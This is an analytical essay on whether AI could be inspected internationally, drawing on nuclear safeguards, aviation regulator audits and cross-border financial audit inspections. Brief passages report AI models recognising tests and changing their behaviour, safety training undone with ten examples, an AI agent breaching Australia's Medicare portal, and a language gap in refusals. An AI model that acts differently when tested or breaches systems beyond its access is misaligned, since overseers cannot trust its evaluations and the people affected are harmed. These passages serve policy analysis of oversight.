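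A state without nuclear weapons may take material out of safeguards for a military purpose such as submarine propulsion, provided it does not make explosives. It has to tell the IAEA how much material is involved and agree with the agency on when safeguards will resume, but the agency has no right to approve the project or learn its classified details. A comparable exemption for AI would be much harder to police, because a developer could give the armed forces a copy of a model and keep using the original.

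The five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have the lightest terms. Each has made a "voluntary offer" listing the facilities that the IAEA may inspect, and the agency chooses from the list. The agency aims only to detect whether material leaves the selected sites when it should not. It does not try to establish that these countries have no undeclared material, since they are allowed to have weapons.

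The two countries that matter most for AI have thus never accepted in the nuclear field the kind of inspection an AI inspectorate would require. Unlike full nuclear inspection, which binds countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons, an AI agreement would have to bind the countries that already lead in AI.

### Iran closes its doors

Iran began applying the Additional Protocol under a 2015 nuclear deal with major powers. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021. Inspectors could still visit declared sites under Iran's comprehensive agreement.

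In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. On 25 June Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, pointed out that a national law may create duties within a country but not for the IAEA (IAEA, 2025). The safeguards agreement was still in force, yet in November the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but to none of the damaged ones.

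In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" after the attacks (IAEA, 2026). War broke out again on 28 February. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, notes that the agency then stopped verification in Iran.

An interim peace accord in June left inspectors' access in dispute. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Grossi believed the accord required inspections, while Iran's deputy foreign minister denied any plan to admit inspectors. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility. The same month, the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. On 13 November the IAEA reported that it still could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared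 material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

Before the strikes, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Nobody outside Iran can now confirm where the stockpile is. According to Kelly, Grossi said in June that the first job would be to check whether the agency's seals were intact and whether any material was missing.

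Inspection was still valuable, because without it other governments would know much less about how much uranium to look for. They also learned quickly that the agency had lost access. But they have not been able to restore that access with a binding agreement, a board resolution or military force.

The use of force may have made matters worse. In its letter, Iran cited the attacks and the continuing threats, and argued that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". The draft superintelligence treaty by Scher and colleagues would also permit military strikes as a last resort. A government that expected such strikes might see the treaty's register of data centres as a list of targets, and hide the centres it most wanted to keep.

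### Saudi Arabia and North Korea

Saudi Arabia has a comprehensive agreement but has not signed the Additional Protocol, and a planned nuclear deal with the United States would not require it to. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a Reuters report from November 2026, describes proposed terms under which inspectors already on a covered site could enter any part of it with two hours' notice, but would otherwise have to give at least 24 hours. They would have no comparable right to visit an undeclared site.

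These terms provide strict checks on whether a country's declarations are correct, but much weaker checks on whether they are complete, the weakness that Iraq exposed. Grossi called the terms "very satisfactory", though he would like more countries to sign the protocol. He is running for UN secretary-general and needs the United States not to block him. American lawmakers have yet to approve the deal. If they do, the United States will have accepted a lower standard of inspection for a partner, and other countries may ask for the same.

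North Korea has kept inspectors out since it expelled them in 2009, and the IAEA now monitors it mainly by satellite. Grossi told the board in November that the country had extended an enrichment plant at its Yongbyon complex. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* lists readiness to return "if and when requested" among the agency's priorities. Satellites can also photograph a new AI data center, but the images won't show which model is running inside.

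### What would an AI inspector count?

Nuclear accounting works because plutonium is physical, difficult to make and impossible to copy. If a thief takes 8 kg from a store, the store has 8 kg less. Model weights are a computer file, so a thief can copy them and leave the original unchanged, and an inspector would find nothing missing.

Other things are easier to count, though none of them is a full substitute:

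| What to count | What the inspector could learn | What the inspector could miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | How much computing power a declared site has | What the operator uses it for |
| Chip-hours | Whether declared work explains the chips' time | Dangerous work that takes little time |
| Copies of a model | Where the developer reports keeping them | A stolen or undeclared copy |
| Test scores | What a declared model did during the test | Abilities that the test did not bring out |

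Chips are the most promising thing to inspect, partly because they are concentrated in a few countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China about 15%. If both governments admitted inspectors, inspections could cover roughly 90% of that computing power.

But people can smuggle chips. Gomes reports that American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at $500,000. At that price, $160 million would buy about 5,000 chips, enough for more than 300 clusters of 16, the largest size their treaty would leave undeclared.

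Counting chip-hours is the closest equivalent to the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its records account for only 700,000, the other 20,000 are unaccounted for. At the rate Scher and colleagues estimate, that is enough for about 7 × 10^22 operations, less than 1% of the 10^25 above which the EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities.

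The comparison between computing power and a significant quantity of plutonium breaks down over time. The physics of plutonium does not change, so 8 kg is as good a warning level now as it was decades ago. But the computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, by one estimate to a third of its previous level each year. If the same were true of plutonium, the warning level would fall from 8 kg to about 0.3 kg in three years.

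Some dangerous work uses so little computing power that counting chip-hours would not reveal it. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. Gomes still wants an international body comparable to the IAEA and security features in the chips themselves, but accepts that no single mechanism covers every threat.

Testing the model directly would avoid some of these problems, but it would create a new one. An inspector's presence does not change the weight of plutonium, whereas recent AI models can recognise a test and change their behaviour. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that even full access to weights and training logs does not solve this, and concludes that transparency stops being the right remedy for such systems.

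That objection goes too far when applied to an inspectorate, because inspectors with access to logs could still find that a company trained a model it had not declared, or skipped a test it had promised to run. The objection is much stronger against using an inspection to certify that a model is safe. Nuclear safeguards also have a narrow purpose. An inspector can account for all the uranium in a reactor without establishing that the reactor is safe to operate. The analogy therefore works best for an AI agreement that limits something countable, such as chips or the size of training runs, and worst for one that limits what models can do.

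### What would settle the question

Countries without frontier developers would probably accept AI inspectors fairly easily, just as countries with almost no nuclear material accept the IAEA. Their consent would be little evidence that the United States and China would accept inspectors too. Many countries accepted nuclear inspection in exchange for civilian technology, but no other country has more advanced AI to offer the United States.

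A voluntary offer would be the easiest first step. The United States offered to accept nuclear inspections in 1967 to answer complaints from countries such as West Germany that inspections would burden only their industries. For AI, Washington and Beijing could each list a few commercial data centres or models and let an international team choose which to inspect. The team would not detect hidden projects, but it could test whether managed access protects a developer's secrets well enough for the host to invite it back.

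The decisive test would be an inspection the host would rather avoid. Inspectors from a body that neither government controls would have to enter a leading developer in each country, choosing the date and site themselves, and report a serious violation. If both governments then let the inspectors return, that would be strong evidence that AI powers can accept inspection. A signed treaty would be much weaker evidence, since Iran's safeguards agreement is still in force while its bombed sites remain closed to inspectors.

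If either government refused to allow an examination of one declared commercial model, on the developer's own machines and with no copy leaving the building, better technology for protecting secrets probably wouldn't change its mind. Neither government has publicly offered to allow such an examination.

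## Can countries rely on one another's regulators? What aviation shows

Governments that would never let foreign inspectors examine their AI developers might still accept the findings of another country's regulator about the developers based there. Civil aviation has worked this way for about 80 years. When an airliner registered in Kenya lands in Paris, French officials accept the certificate from Kenya's aviation authority instead of certifying the plane again.

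Aviation shows that nearly 200 countries, including rivals, can rely on one another's regulators. But this depends on a few well-funded authorities that can check for themselves when something goes wrong, and AI has fewer such authorities.

### The Chicago bargain

The rules come from the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Article 1 gives each state "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory (UK Foreign Office, *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, 1953). A state can therefore keep foreign airlines out, and Article 6 requires its permission for every scheduled international service.

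Article 33 requires a state to recognise the airworthiness certificates and crew licences issued by the country where an aircraft is registered, provided that country's requirements meet the international minimum. Under Article 37, ICAO sets the minimum, and states promise to make their rules as uniform as practicable. Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard if it notifies ICAO immediately, and ICAO then tells the other members.

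The right to differ probably made the treaty easier to sign, and the treaty limits how much it affects other countries. If an aircraft fell short of an airworthiness standard when its regulator certified it, its certificate must list every shortcoming, and the aircraft needs permission from each foreign country it enters. Any country can also search a foreign aircraft on landing and inspect its papers.

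The bargain has lasted. ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000) lists the amendments in force by that year, and none changed Articles 1, 33, 37 or 38.

The aviation system depends on two things that AI lacks. Article 33 works only because there is a minimum standard to compare a certificate with, and governments have not agreed on one for frontier models. Each aircraft also has the nationality of the one country where it is registered, so everyone knows which regulator is responsible. A model may be developed in one country, trained in a second and run on servers in ten others, so a treaty would have to settle which of them issues the certificate.

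Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) points out that formal treaties were also more likely to win support in 1944, as the Second World War was ending, than they are today. It suggests borrowing useful functions from bodies such as ICAO instead of looking for the single institution that best suits AI. For a universal audit interface, the most useful function to study is ICAO's audit of national regulators.

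### How ICAO audits a regulator

ICAO began its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme in 1999, after accidents rose in the previous decade. By January 2025 it had examined 187 of its 193 members. Its auditors examine governments, not airlines, airports or aircraft.

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* explains that auditors look for eight "critical elements" of safety oversight. Five are things the state has set up: an aviation law, detailed regulations, a working authority, qualified staff and technical guidance. The other three are the authority's tasks: licensing companies and people, monitoring them afterwards, and resolving the safety problems it finds.

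For each element, auditors work through standard "protocol questions" and mark each one satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. The burden of proof is on the state, because an answer without enough evidence counts as unsatisfactory. ICAO used 790 questions for its audits from 2022 to 2024, and the next edition has 851, according to ICAO. The score, called effective implementation, is simple:

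Effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

Varania, an invented country, does not design or build aircraft. If 90 of the 790 questions do not apply to it for that reason, 700 remain.

| What the questions cover | Applicable | Satisfactory | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, regulations, authority, staff and guidance | 440 | 352 | 80% |
| Licensing, surveillance and resolving problems | 260 | 138 | 53% |
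| All questions | 700 | 490 | 70% |

Varania now rewrites some regulations and procedures, and ICAO accepts 35 more answers. Varania's score rises to 75% (525 ÷ 700), although its inspectors have not visited any more airlines. ICAO can confirm this kind of improvement from documents without sending anyone to the country. It does calculate a separate score for the last three elements, and another for the questions that matter most to safety. But ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the USOAP CMA* mentions an expert review that found some questions unrelated to safety oversight, which distorts the score further.

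An audit of AI regulators would have the same weakness. A country could copy another's AI law in a few months and score well on legislation without employing anyone who could test a model.

Anyone can look up a country's scores in ICAO's online viewer, *USOAP Results*. ICAO also has a stronger warning, the "significant safety concern". It applies when a state creates an immediate risk to international aviation by letting a company or person keep using an approval without meeting the minimum requirements. ICAO gives the details to all its members so that they can protect themselves. ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly* (2025) reports one new case in 2025.

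ICAO runs separate audits of aviation security, which covers threats such as terrorism, and shares the results with member states but not with the public. AI regulators could similarly publish scores for their laws and staffing but share the details of dangerous tests only with one another.

### An average of 69%

ICAO reported in July 2026 that the worldwide average score reached 69% in 2025. Among the 159 states with enough data, ICAO found that the average rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. At that pace, it would take about 26 more years to reach 85%, the target that ICAO (2025) gives for European states by 2026.

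The average hides a wide spread. At the end of 2024, the scores for four of the eight elements were:

| Element | Europe and North Atlantic | Western and Central Africa | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 84.5% | 82.6% | 78.3% |
| Qualified technical staff | 67.3% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Surveillance | 76.8% | 48.5% | 63.1% |
| Resolving safety problems | 70.5% | 35.7% | 57.1% |

Laws in Western and Central African countries score almost as well as those in the European region, but these countries' score for resolving safety problems is only half as high. Enforcing a law is harder than writing one because regulators need inspectors, money and political support to find faults and make companies fix them.

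Scores also change a lot between audits. ICAO compared successive audits of the same countries between 2014 and 2024. The score rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fell in the other 39 (about 44%), by an average of 15 points. An old score is therefore weak evidence that a regulator is still competent.

Many scores are old, however. ICAO carried out 15 safety audits in 2025, and at that rate it would need about 13 years to audit every member once. It gives priority to riskier countries, so others may wait longer. Findings about an AI regulator from 13 years ago would long predate ChatGPT. In the audit programme's newsletter, *Insight* (2026), its new head sees a clear need to explore time limits for old results, but ICAO has not decided on any.

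It is hard to say how much safer these audits have made flying. Fatal accidents have fallen since 1999, and ICAO credits the audits along with better technology and other safety measures, but its figures do not separate the effect of each. Airlines had only four fatal accidents on 38 million flights in 2025, too few to usefully compare countries with high and low audit scores. Aviation authorities can at least check their judgments against the number of crashes, while AI regulators have no comparable record of failures.

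### Where the force comes from

ICAO cannot ground an aircraft. Under the Convention, its Council can report a breach to other states, and then to ICAO's Assembly if the offending state does nothing. The International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues propose would issue certificates that countries could lose, but ICAO has no such certificate. Pressure to comply comes from countries with large markets, which can refuse airlines permission to land.

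The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated other countries' aviation authorities since 1992, seven years before ICAO started its audit programme. It puts authorities that meet ICAO standards in Category 1 and the rest in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers. Mexico, a neighbour and major trading partner of the United States, was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023.

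The EU has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. It can ban a single airline or all the airlines overseen by a weak national authority. In 2007 it banned every Indonesian airline, and it lifted the last of those bans in 2018.

The United States and the EU decide on these measures themselves and sometimes depart from ICAO's findings. ICAO announced a significant safety concern about Thailand in 2015, and the FAA moved the country to Category 2 later that year, but the EU reviewed the same problems and imposed no ban. ICAO withdrew its concern in 2017, but the United States did not restore Thailand to Category 1 until 2025. Even if AI regulators could earn an international certificate, authorities in the largest markets would probably still make their own judgments.

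American and European restrictions fall mostly on poorer countries, which tend to have weaker regulators and can do little in return. In AI, the regulators that matter most to other countries are in the United States and China, and few governments could shut out either country's products and manage without them. In one major aviation case, the rest of the world had to decide whether to keep trusting the American regulator.

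### When the trusted regulator was wrong

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Authorities in Europe, China and elsewhere accepted the design after more limited checks of their own. Article 33 covers certificates for individual aircraft, so authorities accept new designs largely under separate agreements with one another.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push its nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

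China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash. Singapore, the United Kingdom and the EU followed on 12 March. The FAA saw no basis for grounding it that day, but did so on 13 March after new evidence pointed to similarities between the two crashes. The other authorities had stopped relying on the FAA's judgment within two days of the second crash, before anyone had established the cause. The Convention leaves room for this, since Article 9 lets a state restrict flights temporarily for public safety if it treats aircraft of all nationalities alike.

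The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the approval work on its behalf. Later in 2019, a review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that the FAA had known too little about the software to judge Boeing's certification plans independently. An ICAO audit might have checked whether the FAA supervised such delegation properly, but would not have re-examined the design. An AI regulator that relies on a developer's own tests could fail in the same way, even if it scored well in an audit.

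The review is also an encouraging precedent for AI. China's aviation authority was one of the nine, so the United States let Chinese experts examine how its regulator had approved a valuable American product. But it did so only after two crashes and a worldwide grounding, when Boeing badly needed foreign regulators to let the aircraft fly again.

The FAA cleared the modified aircraft in November 2020. The EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) did its own review and test flights, and cleared it in January 2021 with extra conditions, including a ban on using the autopilot for some high-precision landings. China approved the changes in December 2021, but its airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

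These authorities still accept most American certificates, so reliance has not collapsed. The case suggests that reliance needs a second authority able to check the first. Even in aviation, only a handful of authorities have the engineers to review an airliner's design in depth, so most countries had to follow one of them.

### What could most countries certify?

AI oversight has much less of this spare capacity. EASA has around 800 staff, while the EU's unit for evaluating AI models has 36. The International Network, which develops common AI testing methods, covers 35 countries if every EU state counts, so about 158 of ICAO's 193 members are outside it. China and a few others outside the network have their own testers, but most countries have no public body that could test a frontier model thoroughly.

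ICAO's "not applicable" mark would help here. Varania does not lose points for having no aircraft designers to supervise. An AI audit could likewise put its questions about training, model weights and tests before release only to countries where companies develop frontier models. The other countries could certify things they are able to check:

- whether hospitals, banks and public offices follow national rules when they use AI
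- how a model on public sale behaves in local languages, which needs only black-box access
- whether the country has an office that receives incident reports and can order a service to stop.

Tests in local languages could be useful to everyone. A team in California may not notice that a model refuses to write a fraudulent message in English but writes a convincing one in Amharic.

A country could not learn from any of this whether the model could help someone build a weapon, or whether its developer had hidden a bad test result. Most governments would have to trust the developer's home regulator on those points. They trusted the FAA in much the same way in 2017, but when that trust proved misplaced, European and Chinese engineers could examine the aircraft themselves.

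Small countries could share a regulator. ICAO notes that states without enough resources may delegate safety work to a regional organisation or to another state. The delegating state remains responsible, however, and still needs enough staff to deal with the regional body and use its reports. An East African AI agency could start with Kenya, which already belongs to the AI network, and give Kenya's neighbours access to the same testers.

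ICAO also assesses these regional bodies on request. It says it completed the first assessment under its revised programme in October 2024, for the East African Community's aviation safety agency. ICAO's Council approved a plan in 2019 to recognise regional bodies formally, but ICAO later replaced recognition with a score that governments can use to judge how much confidence to place in a body before they delegate work to it. AI regulators could reasonably start with a score too, since countries could use it even if they disagreed about the pass mark.

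### Who would pay?

The regional aviation bodies pay for their own assessments. ICAO plans a simpler fee to make it easier to take part, which suggests that cost has put some off. ICAO also depends on governments to lend it qualified auditors for its audits of states.

A regional AI agency might cost each member fairly little. Suppose 15 countries want five developers audited every year and split the cost equally. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their lowest grade of audit costs up to $600,000, so five audits would cost up to $3 million, or $200,000 per country. Their second grade starts at $1 million, so the total would be at least $5 million, or about $333,000 per country. The agency would also need permanent staff to choose the auditors and interpret their reports.

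Many governments could afford this, so gaining access to developers and finding skilled people are likely to be bigger obstacles. No developer has to admit the agency's auditors, and only a few people in the world can run the more demanding tests. Aviation authorities still struggle to hire qualified staff after decades of practice, and AI companies can pay specialists far more than a public agency can.

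AI developers could contribute by paying a fee as a condition of selling in the region, much as aircraft manufacturers pay EASA for its certification work. The law should fix the fee and make it due whatever the result, so that developers could not reward a lenient auditor. Fifteen countries together would also collect the fee more easily than one poor country alone.

Aviation gives some reason to think that spending money on weak regulators helps. In Western and Central Africa, the score for qualified staff rose from 34.5% to 61% in ten years. Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that Nigeria's overall score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026. The 2026 score needs some caution because it followed a validation mission, which checks whether a country has fixed the faults that earlier auditors found and does not repeat the full audit.

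### How to tell whether reliance works

An agreement between AI regulators to accept each other's findings would be weak evidence by itself that they can rely on one another. It would be stronger evidence if a regulator found a serious fault in a model from its own country and warned the others before anyone was hurt. If the American testing centre only ever cleared American models, other governments could not tell whether the models were safe or the centre was lenient.

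Governments could also repeat some of the tests. Suppose country C accepts country A's reports but secretly chooses a few models to test again, with the same access that A had. If A misses a serious fault in 30% of models and C always finds it, C has a 17% chance of finding no missed faults after five repeat tests (0.7^5). After ten, the chance is below 3%. A few regulators could do this on behalf of all the others, provided they published how often their results disagreed with the original reports.

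The hardest test would be a public disagreement between two regulators. If C suspended a model that A had cleared, as China did with the MAX, the developer would have to give C enough evidence for its own review. If A's government responded with trade threats, smaller countries would learn that they could rely on A's regulator but could not challenge its decisions.

Countries would also need a right to investigate harm on their own territory. Under Article 26 of the Chicago Convention, the country where a serious accident happens opens the inquiry, and the country where the aircraft is registered may send observers. An equivalent rule for AI would have put Australia in charge of investigating the OpenAI agent's breach of the country's Medicare portal.

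## Can auditors cross borders when secrecy laws differ? What financial audit shows

A regulator that does not trust a foreign certificate will want to see the evidence behind it, but that evidence may be in a country whose law forbids showing it to foreigners. Financial regulators have dealt with this problem for decades because companies often sell shares on foreign stock exchanges.

For more than ten years, China kept American inspectors away from the records of its audit firms. It granted access in 2022, after the United States threatened to ban many Chinese companies from American stock markets. This is the best precedent for a rival power opening sensitive commercial records to foreign officials. But the inspectors saw the auditors' files, not the companies' own systems, and the threat that led to the deal would be hard to repeat for AI.

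### Four layers of rules

Accounting standards determine what goes into a company's accounts. More than 140 of the roughly 170 jurisdictions that the IFRS Foundation has profiled require International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) for most listed companies. American companies use a different set, known as US GAAP.

Auditing standards cover how an auditor checks those accounts, for example when to ask a company's customers directly what they owe it. About 130 jurisdictions use the International Standards on Auditing (ISA) or have committed to them. The United States again has its own standards.

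Companies pay private firms to audit their accounts. The largest are the "Big Four" networks (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Each network is a group of separate national firms, so KPMG's Chinese member is subject to Chinese law even when its client's shareholders are American.

Public overseers then inspect the auditors. In the United States this is the job of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and, instead of repeating them, read the working papers, which record what the auditor tested, what it found and why it reached its conclusion.

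National differences remain in every layer. Suppose a carmaker earns $12 million before deducting $10 million spent developing a new engine. Under US GAAP, it normally deducts the whole $10 million that year and reports a profit of $2 million. Under IFRS, it must treat development spending that meets certain conditions as an asset, so its profit that year could be as high as $12 million. The EU adopts each international standard separately and has left out part of one on hedging. China's standards are close to IFRS but do not let a company reverse a write-down on a factory that regains its value. Britain adds its own requirements to the ISAs, and France makes many large groups hire two auditors.

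Investors can work with both IFRS and US GAAP accounts because each set of rules is precise enough for them to know what a number means. Since 2007 the American securities regulator, the SEC, has accepted IFRS accounts from foreign companies without requiring them to convert the figures to US GAAP. AI regulators could also work with two or three test standards if each were as precise.

### China closes the files

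The 2002 law that created the PCAOB covers any firm that audits a company listed in the United States, wherever the firm is. But Chinese rules from 2009 required working papers that auditors produced in China for overseas listings to stay there, and nobody could send papers containing state secrets abroad without approval. The rules also required Chinese officials to lead any inspection by a foreign regulator. Since March 2020, China's Securities Law has also barred foreign regulators from directly collecting evidence in the country.

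China's definition of state secrets includes some information about economic development, so an auditor of a state oil company could not easily tell which audit papers it could safely hand over. In December 2012 the SEC accused the Chinese members of the Big Four of withholding papers on clients it suspected of fraud, and the firms replied that handing them over would break Chinese law. An SEC judge ordered a six-month suspension from American work, but the firms settled in 2015 for $500,000 each before it took effect.

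Secrecy laws alone do not explain the deadlock. The American law firm Skadden (2021) lists foreign laws that have obstructed inspections, including data protection laws, state secrecy laws and "gatekeeper" laws, which let an auditor send its papers only through the local regulator. *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (Flook, 2021) quotes the board's finding that it had met similar requirements elsewhere and still reached agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities. China insisted on reviewing the papers first and on a cooperation agreement, but the board said China kept taking positions that stopped any such agreement from being completed or carried out.

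In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that staff had invented about $310 million of sales. American politicians had complained about Chinese audits for years and could now cite this scandal as an example.

### The threat of delisting

In December 2020 the United States enacted the *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*. Each year the PCAOB would decide whether a foreign authority was preventing complete inspections. If it was, the SEC would list the companies that used the affected auditors, and after three consecutive years on the list it would ban trading in their shares on American exchanges and over the counter.

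A company could end the ban by hiring an auditor that the PCAOB had inspected. If its auditor later went uninspected for one more year, a second ban would last at least five years. Listed companies also had to show that their government did not control them, and foreign ones had to name any Chinese Communist Party officials on their boards.

PCAOB (2021) found that positions taken by Chinese authorities prevented complete inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong. Fifteen audit firms there had signed audit reports for 191 public companies, together worth about $1.9 trillion. The SEC later identified more than 170 companies that used auditors the PCAOB could not fully inspect, according to National Law Review.

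China signed a protocol with the PCAOB on 26 August 2022, 20 months after the law passed. According to PCAOB (2022), the protocol had to meet three conditions:

- The board alone would choose the firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting Chinese authorities.
- Inspectors would see complete working papers and could keep what they needed.
- They could interview anyone who had worked on the audits and take testimony.

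The Chinese securities regulator described the same deal differently, saying the Americans would obtain papers through Chinese regulators and question staff with Chinese participation and help. Both descriptions can be true, because the Americans got everything they asked for with China as the intermediary. Inspectors could read some papers, such as those containing personal data, but not take them away.

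That compromise is useful for AI because a government could say at home that no foreigner had direct access, and the foreign inspectors would still receive complete evidence. It would work only if the inspectors could prove that nobody had removed any of the evidence.

### What the inspectors found

The board tested the agreement before declaring it a success. More than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong from September to November 2022, inspecting two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PwC in Hong Kong. They began with five audits and later added three more. Two of these, one per firm, were audits in which the firm had done only part of the work, and the third was added after one of the firms disclosed new information on the first day. The staff deliberately picked the kinds of client whose papers China had previously withheld, including large state-owned enterprises.

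China delivered two large batches of documents on time and arranged the interviews. In December the PCAOB withdrew its 2021 finding. Congress nevertheless changed the law so that any later obstruction would lead to a trading ban after two years instead of three.

The inspection reports came out in May 2023:

| Firm | Audits inspected | Audits with serious deficiencies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG Huazhen | 4 | 4 | 100% |
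| PwC Hong Kong | 4 | 3 | 75% |

A serious deficiency here means inspectors thought the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion on the accounts or on the company's financial controls. For example, an auditor might have accepted a list of sales without checking enough of the deliveries, though the sales could still be real. The inspectors reviewed only eight audits, chosen partly for their risk, so the results can't show how common bad audits are in China. The PCAOB called the deficiency rates unacceptable but consistent with first inspections in other countries. KPMG Huazhen acknowledged the findings and said it had taken steps to address them, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB uncovers problems in first China and Hong Kong inspections*.

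The results are good evidence that access was real. If China had steered the inspectors towards the best audits, they would probably not have found serious problems in seven out of eight. The board then fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million in November 2023, according to PCAOB's *All International Updates*. In July 2025 it also struck off a Hong Kong firm over its work for Luckin and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

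### Access and its limits in 2026

American inspectors still have access four years later. In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China and watched an inspection in Shanghai, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that he was the first head of the board to visit the mainland since the protocol, and that the American side again said it would not lower its standards there.

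But some companies have put themselves beyond the inspectors' reach by delisting. Two weeks before China signed the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Two state airlines followed in January 2023. The threat of delisting therefore worked best on companies that needed American investors, while some of those with the most sensitive records could leave.

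Newer listings raise a different problem. In *Financial Statement Auditors*, a 2025 speech, a PCAOB board member said about 70 companies from mainland China had listed in the United States so far that year, most with auditors from outside China. The PCAOB can inspect those auditors more easily, but they may leave much of the work to people in China. The PCAOB reports that in December 2025 it penalised an American firm partly for failing to supervise an unregistered Chinese firm.

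American officials suspect that China may be exploiting such gaps. *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, asked new board members to check whether companies listed in the United States get "robust access by competent auditors". He questioned the quality of the auditors as well as access to their papers.

The PCAOB is changing too. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the plan. The board's chair, Logothetis, wants to revamp the inspection programme (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). In June the board proposed to stop requiring the largest audit firms to have an outside expert assess their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*), and in September it adopted amendments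 to its quality control rules. It also planned to close its office for investors' interests (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

The board found that audits improved in 2025, according to *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026). But other countries that relied on an American overseer of AI auditors would have no vote on whether Washington weakened it.

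### Two attempts at a common file

Inspectors read working papers, but regulators and investors increasingly load company data directly into their software. The formats for this data are the closest thing in finance to a literal audit interface.

XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) attaches a computer-readable tag to each figure in a company's accounts. A tag might identify 5,000,000 as revenue, in euros, for 2025. Software can then find the same item in thousands of reports without anyone retyping it. The SEC began requiring XBRL in 2009, and the EU introduced it for listed companies' annual reports from the 2020 financial year, with an option to wait a year.

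The United States and the EU share the format but use different dictionaries of tags. American companies mostly use one based on US GAAP, and the EU's is based on IFRS. A company can also create a tag when no standard one fits. In the EU it must usually "anchor" the new tag to the closest standard one, so software can at least classify "premium coffee revenue" as revenue. The SEC has no such rule. EU auditors also check the tagging, which American auditors are not required to do.

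The tax world's attempt is the Standard Audit File for Tax (SAF-T), which the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, published in 2005 and revised in 2010. It puts a company's accounts, customers, suppliers, ledger entries and invoices into one layout for tax inspectors. The OECD let countries adapt the file, and they did:

| Country | Since | What companies prepare | When they send it |
|---|---|---|---|
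| Portugal | 2008 | A national file for invoices and accounts | Invoice data every month |
| Poland | 2016 | Separate files for VAT, ledgers, bank statements, stock and invoices | VAT records every month; others yearly or on request |
| Norway | 2020 | One file, with accounts matched to national codes | When the tax authority asks |

A company with branches in all three countries has to build three different exports, and a program that reads the Norwegian file cannot read a Polish one without changes. Tax authorities also lost an easy way to compare the two sides of a transaction. If a Norwegian branch recorded a €1 million sale to the Polish branch, software that reads a common format could check whether the Polish branch recorded a purchase of the same size. With national versions, someone has to translate the fields first. The common design probably still saves software makers some work,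 since the files cover similar material.

An AI test file would face the same pressure as soon as countries began adding fields for their own laws. The best protection would be to put the basic details of each test in a small core that no country could change, and to keep national additions separate. The EU's anchoring rule is also worth copying. Under a similar rule, a developer that invented its own measure of hacking ability would have to link that measure to the nearest standard one.

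### When the company pays its auditor

Financial audit has a conflict of interest that no file format can fix. The company chooses and pays the firm that audits it, so an auditor that reports bad news may lose the client. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other services. Enron went bankrupt the next year, and Andersen collapsed soon after.

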